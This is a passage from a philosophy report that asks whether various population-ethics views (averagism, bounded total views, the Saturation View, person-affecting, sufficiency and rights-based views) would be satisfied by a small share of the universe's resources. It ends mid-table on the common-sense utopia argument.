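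The background population needed to change averagists' choice can be surprisingly small. In the earlier choice between doubling the welfare of 10 billion people and adding 10 trillion people at welfare 1.5, averagists prefer doubling welfare if nobody else exists. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, they switch to adding people once the background population exceeds about 3.3 billion, if its average welfare is zero. With a background population of 10¹⁷, adding people raises the average about 1,500 times as much as doubling welfare does, which is about the same ratio as on the total view.

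The actual background is much larger than 3.3 billion. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time in the past 66 million years, and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

These numbers make averagism nearly linear for choices about the next few centuries, but not for choices about galaxies. A planet with 10 billion people, each living for a century, has 10¹⁷ lives in a billion years. If Earth's past were the entire background, averagists would be half saturated after settling about seven stars (counting mammals) or 5,000 (counting all vertebrates). Both are negligible fractions of 10²² stars.

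Life elsewhere could change this. The universe is at least 100 times as large as the part we can reach, so if civilisations are spread evenly, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence. With a background population 100 times as large as the greatest population we could create, half of our resources would give an averagist 50.2% of the attainable gain, so the gain would be almost proportional to resources. Tarsney and Thomas call this possibility entirely speculative and put much less confidence in it than in their count of animals. If distant civilisations are happier than any people we could create, every new person would lower the average, and an averagist would think creating more people makes things worse.

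Averagists might try to shrink the background population by giving simple animals less weight. If a mouse counts as a fiftieth of a person and mice are taken as typical mammals, the background is still equivalent to about 10¹⁶ people. Weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons leaves 10¹³.

Averagists could also count only those whom our choices could affect in principle, which leaves out the past and the unreachable galaxies. That would make averagism satiable again, but it puts people with the same values in conflict. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, with names added, Alice must create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before Bob chooses, or one with a welfare of −1, who will live after he chooses. Bob will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

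- If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob ignores this person as part of the past and creates one person at 6. Alice counts both people and gets an average of 3.
- If she creates the person at −1, Bob has to count this person and creates three people at 5 to dilute the loss. The average is 3.5.

So Alice deliberately creates someone with a bad life, although both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

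Egalitarian theories that subtract a penalty for inequality also become additive against a large background population, and behave like prioritarianism. An exception is a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. Tarsney and Thomas show that, under this theory, if enough people already have a welfare of 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. The theory also has an implication they consider crazy, which is that one excellent life, slightly below the best in the background, can do more harm than any number of even better lives could make up for.

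### A ceiling on the whole universe

The same algebra applies to a ceiling on the value of everything that exists. Let B be the welfare that exists regardless of what we do, measured in flourishing solar systems, and let the value of the universe be S/(S + k), where S is all the welfare in it. If humanity adds R solar systems, the gain is proportional to

R/(R + B + k).

The background moves the saturation point from k to B + k. For the solar-system group, k was a tenth of a solar system. If B is 10²⁴, the new saturation point is about 10²⁴, far more than the 10²² stars within reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such theories are linear in practice, because any smooth concave curve is almost straight over a small enough stretch.

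This depends on B, which is a sum of welfare. If the background consists mostly of small animals whose pleasures and pains roughly cancel, B is close to zero however many there are, and the theory stays satiable.

It also depends on being almost certain about B. When B is 10²⁴, all 10²² stars together are worth only about 10⁻²⁷ of the maximum. When B is zero, a single flourishing solar system is worth 91% of the maximum. If someone gives even a one-in-a-million chance that the universe is otherwise empty of value, nearly all the expected gain comes from that possibility, and one solar system secures about 91% of that gain. The effect is similar but weaker for averagists. If they think the background is equally likely to be only Earth's vertebrates or 100 times as large as anything we could create, about five million stars will give them 99% of the attainable expected gain.

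Beckstead and Thomas use a similar pattern as an objection to ceilings on value. In their example, historians in a utopia are nearly sure that its past was wonderful, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. A bounded theory may favor a policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real over a policy that helps everyone only if it isn't, because further benefits add almost no value to a world that has already been so good. This feature looks perverse here, but it also keeps bounded theories satiable when nobody knows what the rest of the universe contains.

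### Counting only the difference humanity makes

A simpler way to exclude the background is to apply the ceiling to the difference humanity makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making view, only what happens inside our bubble matters, however many other bubbles there are. If the ceiling is low enough, the theory is satiable whatever aliens do.

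Its main problem is that it can violate stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Most decision theorists regard preferring the dominated prospect as a plain mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Hilary Greaves and colleagues for the problem, and a small example shows how it arises. A distant galaxy, which we cannot affect, contains either no happy planets or ten, with equal probability. We have two plans, whose results depend on which it is:

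| Distant galaxy | Plan A adds | Universe under A | Plan B adds | Universe under B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No happy planets | 16 | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| Ten happy planets | 1 | 11 | 5 | 15 |

Under either plan, the universe is certain to have at least 11 happy planets and has an even chance of having at least 15. Only plan A gives it a chance of having 16, so A dominates. But if we value the difference we make by the curve d/(d + 1), where d is the number of planets we add, plan A scores 0.94 or 0.50, an average of 0.72. Plan B scores 0.92 or 0.83, an average of 0.875, so it ranks higher on the difference-making view.

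People who care about their own contribution for its own sake may accept this, much as someone may want to be the one who helps a friend. Anyone who wants to make the universe better will find it harder to accept, because plan B makes the prospects for the universe worse.

### Adding up goods and bads

A low ceiling on the difference we make still leaves open how to treat bad things, such as lives of suffering. A joint view subtracts bads from goods and applies the ceiling to the result. A separate view applies one bounded function to the goods and another to the bads, and then subtracts. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to a future with 5 units of goods and no bads. With k = 1 for goods and bads alike:

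| | 10 goods, 1 bad | 5 goods, no bads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The joint view ranks the first future higher, while the separate view ranks the second higher. Adding more goods to the first future cannot change the separate view's ranking, because even infinitely many would raise that future's value only to 0.5.

At cosmic scale, this makes separate views extremely strict. Suppose that a single flourishing solar system is worth at least half of the maximum, and that the theory treats goods and bads symmetrically. Suppose also that a civilisation spreads to all 10²² stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad ends. The goods are then almost at their maximum, but the bads amount to a solar system's worth and are at least halfway to their own maximum, so the future loses at least half of its attainable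 value. On the solar-system group's curve, it loses 91%. For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's wealth today, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

More resources can even make things worse. Suppose that a civilisation always uses a millionth of its resources for bad ends, however large it grows, and take k = 0.1 for both goods and bads:

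| Stars settled | Goods | Bads | Overall value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.00001 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 100,000 | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The best size is 100 stars. Beyond that, the goods have almost stopped growing, while the bads are still growing quickly. A theory that is satiable in goods can therefore be insatiable in removing bads. Someone who holds it will give up galaxies easily but will care a great deal about what the new owners do with them.

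Dropping the lower bound makes the theory stricter still, and there is a good argument for doing so. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "infernotopia", a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain. We can let it happen, or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the infernotopia ten times larger. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. With a lower bound and k = 0.1, a chance of just over 8% is enough, because the smaller infernotopia is already 91% as bad as anything could be. A theory with a lower bound therefore seems far too willing to risk multiplying the suffering.

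But if the total value of goods has a low upper limit and bads can add up without limit, the worst future that 10²² stars could hold is more than 10²² times as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. A chance of about one in 10²² of that future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that this conclusion might not follow, because if humanity died out, aliens might settle our part of the universe and do worse.

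Joint views tolerate small flaws, but they can make a future's value implausibly sensitive to small additions. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering are exactly balanced by many more galaxies of happiness. The total is zero, so the future is no better than extinction. On the solar-system group's curve, adding one flourishing solar system would raise the future's value to 91% of the best possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it strange that so small a change could matter so much. They conclude that a theory is truly easygoing only if it has a low ceiling, applies it to the difference humanity makes, and combines goods and bads jointly. They consider such theories a narrow and rather implausible subset of the possible views.

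Some theories outside that slice are still satiable in resources. If there is no suffering anywhere, a separate view with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution reaches 91% of its maximum with one solar system. Its holders could leave every other galaxy to the happy-lives group, provided that nobody there was made to suffer.

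## The Saturation View: diminishing value for similar lives

The Saturation View puts a separate ceiling on each kind of experience, whereas bounded total utilitarianism puts a single ceiling on everyone's welfare added together. Under the Saturation View, a happy life adds little value if a vast number of similar lives exist, but almost its full value if few do. MacAskill developed the theory with Christian Tarsney and set it out in April 2026 in *The Saturation View*, a draft from the research organisation Forethought.

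### The monoculture problem

To get the most welfare from a fixed stock of resources, a planner should find the life that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and keep copying it. Hedonium is the hedonist's version of this plan. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. It extends beyond total utilitarianism to views that value average welfare or equality, because a world of identical copies of the best life has the highest possible average and is perfectly equal.

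The proof needs only two principles and can be done with three people. A painter has a welfare of 10, a sailor 9 and a gardener 8.

1. Raise the sailor and the gardener to 10. By Pareto, this is an improvement, because it is better for two people and worse for nobody.
2. Compare the result with a world of three identical painters, each at 10. Anonymity, in the form used here, means that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. So these two are equally good.

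The three painters are therefore better than the original trio. The same argument works for any number of people, however varied and happy they are. A theory based only on welfare levels must either imply this result or leave the two worlds unranked. MacAskill instead rejects the general form of both principles and keeps versions that apply only when the types of experience stay the same.

Nobody has yet faced a clear case of this choice, because governments that enforced uniformity usually also made people less happy. But if digital minds are possible, engineers could search for the happiest design and copy it perfectly.

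### Is variety good in itself?

Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, tests the intuition with a story about space colonies. A society can send out many ships whose founding populations are genetically identical, or fewer ships that each carry a unique population. Livermore stipulates that the identical colonies will produce more welfare in total, even allowing for the risk that they all fail in the same way, and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere. Anyone who still prefers the unique colonies seems to value variety for its own sake. Livermore calls this position "heteric welfarism" and suggests formalising it with a measure of diversity named after the economist Martin Weitzman. (MacAskill wrote in the draft that he knew of no formal theory of population ethics that captured the value of variety. Livermore's is at least a near relative.)

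The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) by asking what we would hope exists on a distant planet we will never see. Schwitzgebel expects most people to hope for many forms of life and many opinions, and admits that this is an appeal to intuition rather than an argument.

MacAskill's main argument starts from choices within one life. Suppose you could live for an extremely long time and either relive your best moment over and over, without ever getting bored, or have a wide range of wonderful experiences. Most people would choose the variety. If the boundaries between people don't matter much morally, as many utilitarians believe, then variety should matter across lives as well. MacAskill also points out that Michelangelo's *David* seems to have had more value than any of its replicas.

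Elliott Thornley objected that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes somebody worse off and benefits no one. *The Reified Referent*, a later critique, develops this objection with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, one gets a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal. In the second, both get the meal. The massage and the meals are all equally good. The Saturation View ranks the first world higher, though neither person would care which world they were in. *The Reified Referent* attributes the supposed improvement to an imaginary spectator who looks into both rooms and prefers the variety.

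In *The Saturation View*, a blog post from May that responds to comments on the draft, MacAskill accepted that the extra value is a feature of the whole pattern and not a benefit to anyone. He replied that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what people get from them. He is right, but this will not persuade those who think only welfare matters. They can explain the intuition by pointing out that variety usually prevents boredom and helps people learn, and that it is a sensible hedge for anyone unsure which experiences are best.

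One reader of the May post suggested that the problem is smaller than it looks. If good relationships need people who differ from each other, the thing to copy is a whole community, and many copies of an improved Earth are much less disturbing than many copies of one blissful moment.

### How the theory counts

The theory turns a population into a number in five steps.

1. Sort experiences into types by their qualities, such as joy or awe, what they are about, and how complex they are. How good an experience is does not form part of its type.
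2. Define a distance between types, so that similar types are close together. The types then form a kind of landscape.
3. Let each experience add intensity to its own place in the landscape and, more weakly, to nearby places. Better experiences add more.
4. Apply a concave, bounded function φ to the intensity at each place. MacAskill calls the result illumination, by analogy with lamps that shine on a colour wheel.
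5. Add up the illumination over the whole landscape. Do the same for bad experiences and subtract.

In the formal version, an experience of type t with welfare u adds |u| × κ(d/r) to the positive or negative intensity at a place s. Here d is the distance from t to s, r is how far the experience reaches, and κ falls from 1 at zero distance to 0 at the edge of that reach. The value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s),

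where I⁺ and I⁻ are the positive and negative intensities, μ measures the size of each part of the landscape, and C(s) sets how much value is available at s. The function φ rises from 0 toward 1, and C has a finite total, so V has a ceiling and a floor.

The Forethought draft includes a toy version with nine types in a three-by-three grid. Experiences in the eight outer cells spread their welfare equally over their own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. The example uses φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Suppose there are two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with 6 and a turquoise one with −4. Red and turquoise are in corners, and purple is in the middle of a side, next to red.

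- Red's total of 8 covers four cells, with 2 in each.
- Purple's 6 covers six cells, with 1 in each. Four of these are red's cells, which now have 3, so their illumination is 3/4. The other two have 1, so theirs is 1/2. The positive total is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.
- Turquoise puts a negative intensity of 1 in four cells, for a total of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

The world's value is 4 − 2 = 2. Doubling the number of experiences of each type would raise it only to about 2.1.

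A monoculture can never be worth more than 6 in this grid, since no type reaches more than six cells, while a varied world can approach 9. The difference shows up well before these limits. For example, 48 units of welfare are worth 5.3 if they all go to purple, but 7.4 if they are divided equally among the eight outer types.

The Repugnant Conclusion is that for any excellent population, some huge population of lives barely worth living would be better. To avoid it, MacAskill adds the condition that barely good experiences can illuminate only a small part of the landscape, so no number of them can match a world of excellent ones. He gives some independent support for this, for example that a bike ride can be barely pleasant but a flash of creative insight can't. He also admits that he includes the condition partly because it gives the right answer. In the LessWrong comments on *The Saturation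 View*, one reader noted that the Repugnant Conclusion returns if every type of experience can occur at low welfare.

### How many galaxies would fill the landscape?

Suppose that the landscape has N separate regions, all equally valuable and equally cheap to fill, and that k lives are enough to bring one region halfway to its ceiling. The best way to use L lives is to divide them equally among the regions. With the toy version's φ, rescaled so that a region is half full at k lives, the share of the maximum is

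(L/N)/(L/N + k) = L/(L + Nk).

This is the solar-system group's curve, but with a saturation point of Nk lives. Whether the Saturation View is satiable depends on how Nk compares with the number of lives the reachable stars could support.

MacAskill suggests that a nearly ideal world would need trillions of trillions of forms of life or experience, so N might be 10²⁴. He is much less definite about k. In the draft, his example is a type that needs trillions of trillions of trillions of copies (10³⁶) to pass the halfway point. But in the newsletter summary, Forethought's *The Saturation View*, he says near-duplicates lose value once there are millions of them.

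The 10²² reachable stars could support 10³⁹ human lives, at 10¹⁷ lives per star over a billion years. Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ digital minds per star raises the total to 10⁵⁴.

| Lives that half fill one region (k) | Saturation point (Nk) | Share of maximum with 10³⁹ lives | Share of maximum with 10⁵⁴ lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | All but 1 part in a billion | All but 1 part in 10²⁴ |
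| 10¹⁵ | 10³⁹ | 50% | All but 1 part in 10¹⁵ |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁶⁰ | 1 part in 10²¹ | 1 part in a million |

If k is a million, the theory is satiable at cosmic scale. Its holders would get half of the maximum value from 10¹³ stars, or about 20 galaxies, and could leave nearly all of the other 20 billion galaxies to someone else. But a common-sense utopia of 10¹⁷ lives would give them only about one ten-trillionth of the maximum. If k is 10³⁶, the theory is insatiable in practice, because even filling the space around every reachable star with digital minds would achieve only a tiny fraction of the maximum.

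Nobody knows which row is right, and better astronomy would not settle it. MacAskill leaves open whether the distances between types, and the sizes and ceilings of regions, correspond to anything outside the theory, and for now he treats them as tools for matching our considered moral judgements. We formed those judgements by considering small populations, where k = 10⁶ and k = 10³⁶ can give almost the same answers. MacAskill also leans toward counting experiences instead of lives. A century contains about three billion seconds, so if k counts second-long experiences, it takes about three billion times fewer century-long lives to fill the landscape.

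The curve could also bend much more suddenly. MacAskill mentions the function φ(x) = x/(1 + x^q)^(1/q). With q = 10, it is linear to within one part in 10,000 up to half of its ceiling, then reaches 93% of the ceiling at x = 1 and 99.99% at x = 2. Someone with this curve would want each extra galaxy as much as the last until the landscape was about half full, and soon afterwards would have almost no interest in more.

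In his May responses, MacAskill argues that if the theory is right, a near-best future is a very narrow target. On this view, even a joyful and diverse civilisation would miss most of the possible value if all its lives were descended from human ones, with nothing alien or artificial. This follows if there are enough resources to fill much of the landscape. But in the table's last row, 10³⁹ lives are too few to fill more than about a thousand regions. Dividing them among 100,000 regions would achieve 99% of the value they could produce. A civilisation with only human-like minds could perhaps span that many regions.

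### When suffering saturates

If bad experiences follow the same kind of curve, a new victim of torture counts for less when many others have suffered in similar ways. Suppose each victim adds one unit of negative intensity to a region with the toy version's φ. The first victim accounts for half of all the value the region can lose, and the thousandth for about a millionth. Adding a great deal of familiar suffering along with one slightly happy life of a new kind could then make the world better. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers his theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

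His main reply is that any theory with a floor on value has similar trouble once people maximise expected value. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or you can act in a way that adds one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If there is enough suffering already, a theory with a floor favours acting. Adding up suffering without limit avoids this but brings fanaticism back. MacAskill would reduce the problem by making the floor extremely low and the curve nearly straight until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies.

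A LessWrong commenter inferred that the suffering of factory-farmed animals might matter less than many people assume, because so many of them have similar experiences. With k = 10³⁶ the discount would be negligible, since even a trillion animals would be far too few for the curve to flatten noticeably, but with k = 10⁶ it would be drastic. A value in between could give nearly full weight to the suffering of today's animals without making the theory insatiable. With k = 10¹⁵, a trillion animals would count for about 0.1% less than on a linear curve, while biological humans living around the reachable stars could still bring value to half the theory's maximum, and digital minds could bring it close to the maximum.

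Some readers also doubted that many different tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill has mixed intuitions about this, and suggests that all bad experiences could belong to a single type. Variety would then not make suffering worse, but if the curve for that type is bounded, each kind of suffering would make every other kind count for less.

### Distant aliens and infinite universes

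The Saturation View gives up separability, so the value of a life here can depend on lives in galaxies we will never see. Tarsney and colleagues objected that averaging within each generation makes irrelevant lives count. The same objection applies to the Saturation View, which Tarsney helped develop.

MacAskill replies that the dependence is limited. If no lives in one population are similar to lives in the other, the values of the two populations add up, so aliens who are nothing like us don't affect our choices, whereas on the average view any alien can affect them. He also finds the remaining cases less strange than they sound. If trillions of exact copies of ancient Egypt had already existed, that would seem to give us a reason to create something new instead of another copy.

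The theory would also be less satiable if aliens have lives similar to ours. If B lives elsewhere are spread over the landscape in the same way as ours, the gain from adding L lives is proportional to L/(L + B + Nk). When B is finite but much larger than L, the gain is nearly proportional to L, as it is with a ceiling on the value of the whole universe.

An infinite and varied universe is harder for the view to handle, because it may contain infinitely many experiences of every type. Every region would then already be full, and nothing we do would add any value. A reader raised this in reply to the May post, and MacAskill had conceded in the draft that we may well live in such a world. One of his answers is to accept that a perfect world cannot get better, but he leans toward using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. An extra happy life would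 then improve even a full region by an infinitesimal amount. For any finite number of similar lives, these gains add up almost exactly in proportion to the number of lives, so the theory would be linear in resources again. But for someone unsure whether the universe is infinite, practically all of the expected gain would come from the finite case, where the saturation point still matters.

### A logarithm instead of a ceiling

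A reader of the Forethought newsletter asked why each region needs a ceiling at all, when a logarithm also gives less and less weight to similar lives. MacAskill did not address this in May. The closest thing to an answer is a note in *Better Futures*, where MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside unbounded curves with diminishing returns because they give up separability and still lead to fanaticism. With a logarithm, enough copies of one life would also be worth more than any finite varied world, though the number of copies would be absurdly large. To match 10²⁴ regions that each hold 10k lives, a single region would need about 11^(10²⁴) × k lives.

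No civilisation could produce that many copies, so with the resources within reach, people using a logarithm would still want variety. The bounded and logarithmic curves are almost the same straight line while the landscape is mostly empty, but they diverge once there are enough resources to fill it. If k is a million and 10³⁹ lives are available, the first 20 galaxies secure half of the attainable value on the bounded curve, but only about 3% on the logarithmic one.

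## Person-affecting, sufficiency and common-sense morality

The Saturation View still calls for an enormous number of lives, but most people's moral views don't seem to. On these views, the people who exist should do well, everyone should have enough, and nobody should suffer abuse. A single solar system looks like ample room for all of that. Views like these are the usual examples of satiable ones, but each has a version that could use the resources of every reachable galaxy.

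### A fixed set of people

Jan Narveson gave person-affecting views their best-known statement. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), he argued that utilitarians should consider only how an act affects people. On his view, failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody, because no one exists to miss out on life. Much later, he summarized his main point by saying that utilitarians are committed to making people happy, but not to making happy people.

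If new people add nothing, all the value has to come from a fixed set of N people. Suppose that a person with resources r has a welfare of r/(r + a), so that an amount a takes each person halfway to the best possible life. Dividing R equally among them gives a total of

N × R/(R + Na).

This is the solar-system group's curve with a saturation point of Na. If a is one ten-billionth of the solar system's resources, 8 billion people reach half their maximum with 80% of those resources, so the view is as satiable as any other.

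This curve bends only because of the assumption about each person's welfare. If each person's welfare rose in proportion to r, the total would rise in proportion to R for any fixed N. The 10²² reachable stars come to more than a trillion for each person now alive, so a person-affecting view is satiable only if nobody could make good use of that many.

### What one person could do with a trillion stars

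With today's technology, people who are already well off clearly gain very little from more resources. Bostrom noted in *Astronomical Waste* that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means, and studies have quantified how welfare varies with income. But future technology might let people spend resources on longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why the returns on those must fall sharply. He also thought it overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some people now alive will benefit from such technology. A 1% chance of living for a billion years is worth 10 million years in expectation, compared with the roughly 40 years that sudden extinction would take from the average person.

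Long lives alone do not require many stars, though. If one star can support 10 billion people for a billion years, as in the earlier examples, everyone now alive could live that long without leaving the solar system. The lives in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are far shorter. That paper assumes that superintelligent AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. People with 40 years left would then gain life expectancy from launching it immediately unless the risk of its killing everyone was above 97%. The stakes for each person are huge, but the resources involved are trivial on a cosmic scale. (In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that the person-affecting stance is not one he would endorse all things considered, but that it may be one component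 of a more plausible view.)

One version of the model gives later years less weight, making the value of t years of life proportional to t^0.74, based on a figure typical of research in health economics. 1,400 years are then worth 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and a billion years are worth about 300,000 times as much as 40. The total value has no ceiling. The figure comes from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, so applying it to a billion years is little more than a guess.

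The people now alive could use up the resources of whole galaxies only if they outlived the sun, enormously enlarged their minds or multiplied. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen take multiplying seriously. They consider uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, and ask how much a very long simulated life would be worth to the person scanned.

A single simulation, even one that runs forever, may be worth surprisingly little. Many philosophers think that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning memories and similar links between earlier and later selves. Suppose these links lose 1% of their strength each year, and the value to you of a future year is proportional to the strength that remains. Fading memory then puts a ceiling on each person's welfare. An endless happy life is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …, or 99 good years,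 and the first 69 years supply half of that.

But a computer that can run one simulation can run many. In an example from Gustafsson and Kosonen, all the simulated years are equally happy:

| | First copy | Second copy | Sum | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy | 4 years | – | 4 | 4 |
| A second, short-lived copy | 4 years | 1 year | 5 | 2.5 |
| Two equal copies | 3 years | 3 years | 6 | 3 |

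They argue for the sum. If the first copy gives you everything that matters in survival, it still does when a short-lived second copy exists elsewhere, so the second row is at least as good for you as the first. The third row is better than the second because one copy loses a year and the other gains two. Two copies with three years each are therefore better for you than one copy with four.

If that is right, your welfare can grow with the number of your copies, and every copy has the same reason to want more. Gustafsson and Kosonen expect demand for computing power to explode. A person-affecting utilitarian who accepted the argument would value resources much as a total utilitarian does, but would fill the galaxies with copies of 8 billion existing people. Anyone who instead averages welfare over copies, treating them like a lottery over which one you will become, has no reason to want more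 than one. The two views disagree about whether a thousandth copy of you, living a life you will never hear about, is good for you.

The fixed set of people may also be much larger than 8 billion. Almost anything we do changes who is later conceived, so person-affecting theorists often assume that only people already alive will exist whatever we choose. But *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) argues that there are reasonable possibilities in which an astronomical number of people will exist regardless. If there were 10³⁰ of them, the saturation point in the formula would rise from 0.8 of a solar system to 10²⁰ solar systems.

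### The asymmetry

Few person-affecting theorists are as neutral about creating miserable people as they are about creating happy ones. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* imagines a button that would create Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Pressing it is clearly wrong, even though Zeke doesn't yet exist. Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) defends the procreation asymmetry, the general principle that there is strong moral reason not to create a life that would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living.

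Under the asymmetry, more resources add no value once existing people are doing as well as they can and nobody is miserable, but there is no limit to the losses. Suppose that a civilisation supports 10¹⁷ lives around each star and that one life in a million is like Zeke's. Each settled star then adds 10¹¹ miserable lives, and 10²² stars add 10³³. On the simplest version of the view, the happy lives don't offset the miserable ones, so settling the last star is as bad as settling the first, as it is for a negative utilitarian.

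The simplest version also makes an empty universe better than almost any populated one. Roberts (2025) notes in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that surely only a few theorists accept that human extinction would be good, and defends the asymmetry against Jeff McMahan's attempts to discredit it. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* draws on an earlier paper arguing that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that extinction would be better. One possible repair would let happy lives cancel out miserable ones without ever counting as a gain. A mostly happy galaxy would then be no worse than an empty one, and the view would be much easier to satisfy. But happy lives would then have some moral weight, which is awkward for anyone who began from Narveson's dictum.

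In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer rejects the asymmetry because no defence of it seems to succeed, and concludes that we have about as much reason to settle other planets with trillions of happy people as to prevent trillions of miserable lives. On this view, value again changes linearly with the number of happy lives as well as miserable ones.

### Enough for each

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz called a principle satiable if people can meet its demands so fully that nothing could satisfy it further. A diminishing principle, on the usual reading, gives weaker reasons for action the closer it is to being met. A principle of relieving hunger is both, because a starving person has a stronger claim to food than a slightly hungry one, and a full person has none. A promise to pay ten people a pound each is satiable but not diminishing, since the tenth payment matters as much as the first.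 A principle on which value rises logarithmically with resources is diminishing but not satiable, since each extra unit adds less value than the last but always adds some.

Raz claimed that the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are all diminishing and satiable. Edward (2022) explains in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable* that Raz counted making people happy as satiable and maximising pleasure as insatiable, and criticised utilitarians for interpreting the first as the second.

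Edward thinks Raz's own treatment of rescue undermines the claim that fundamental principles are satiable. Raz held that a lifeguard who can save either three swimmers or two others, but not all five, has reason to save all five, and that saving three comes closer to full compliance. Edward replies that the obvious reason to think fundamental principles are satiable is that people ought to do only what they can, and saving all five is impossible. He argues that since Raz accepts impossible demands, Raz cannot rule out insatiable ones.

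This conclusion seems hasty. The lifeguard's principle is satiable, but one lifeguard doesn't have enough resources to satisfy it. A second lifeguard could save the other two swimmers, and the principle would then require nothing more. A principle of maximising pleasure, by contrast, would require more no matter how many people helped.

Even so, a principle can be satiable in Raz's sense and still require enormous resources. If each person needs an amount e to have enough, N people need N × e. Wilkinson points out in *How to neglect the long term* that future people may outnumber us by more than 100,000 to 1, and that this raises the moral stakes even for those who see no value in making more people exist. One solar system could provide for that many people over a billion years, but a civilisation of 10³⁹ people would need all 10²² stars. Believers in sufficiency have no reason to create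 those people, but if somebody else does, each of them has a claim to enough.

Some sufficiency views still give weight to benefits above the threshold. *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons* (Huseby 2017) examines Liam Shields's theory that the weight of our reasons to benefit people changes abruptly at the threshold but need not fall to zero. At that point, one reason to benefit a person has been satisfied, in Raz's sense, but others remain. Suppose that each unit of benefit counts as 1 until a person has 100 units, and as a thousandth after that. For someone with a billion units, the first 100 contribute 100 and the rest contribute about a million. This view is insatiable unless the remaining reasons also fade.

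Huseby asks what is satiable in personal autonomy, Shields's main example. Freedom from coercion can be complete, but people can always have more options and better powers of deliberation. At some point extra options would make no practical difference to how anyone lives, but then there seems to be no reason to provide more, which is the strict cut-off Shields wanted to avoid. Huseby compares this to a perfectly nourished person who takes extra vitamin D and gets a tan, which may be welcome but isn't nourishment. Shields could set the threshold lower, but Huseby finds no clear account of where.

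### Duties and rights

Obeying a duty not to kill takes almost no resources. A person can comply with it toward 8 billion people at once by doing anything other than killing, and owning a galaxy would not help them comply.

Duties to bring something about, such as the duty to aid, differ because they require more resources when more people are in need, as sufficiency does. Common-sense morality usually limits how much any one person must give up, so a donor can fulfill the duty while most of the need remains. This limit doesn't apply to someone whose goal is to meet the whole need.

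Respecting rights and preventing violations differ in the same way. You can respect rights without using any resources, but to stop anyone from ever violating them, you would have to watch over every settled star. Robert Nozick called the goal of minimising violations a "utilitarianism of rights", and it grows with the population, as the goal of preventing misery does. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse in *Better Futures*, mentions the view that owning a being with moral status is wrong even if that being enjoys its work. On that view, a civilisation served by digital minds commits more wrongs the more of them it runs. The essay also describes environmentalists who would want most of the cosmos to remain a nature preserve. They can do their own duty by staying at home, but their goal requires nearly every star to be left alone.

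### The common-sense utopia argument

This report has so far assumed that the solar-system group has a low ceiling. The main evidence that ordinary morality has one is an intuition about a choice between two options. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, MacAskill compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The utopia has a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with nature restored and hardly any animal suffering. MacAskill finds that intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia.

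Refusing a 10% chance puts the best future at less than ten times the value of the utopia. The curves from earlier, with R in stars, give very different break-even points:

| Value curve | Chance at which the gamble matches the utopia |
| --- | --- |
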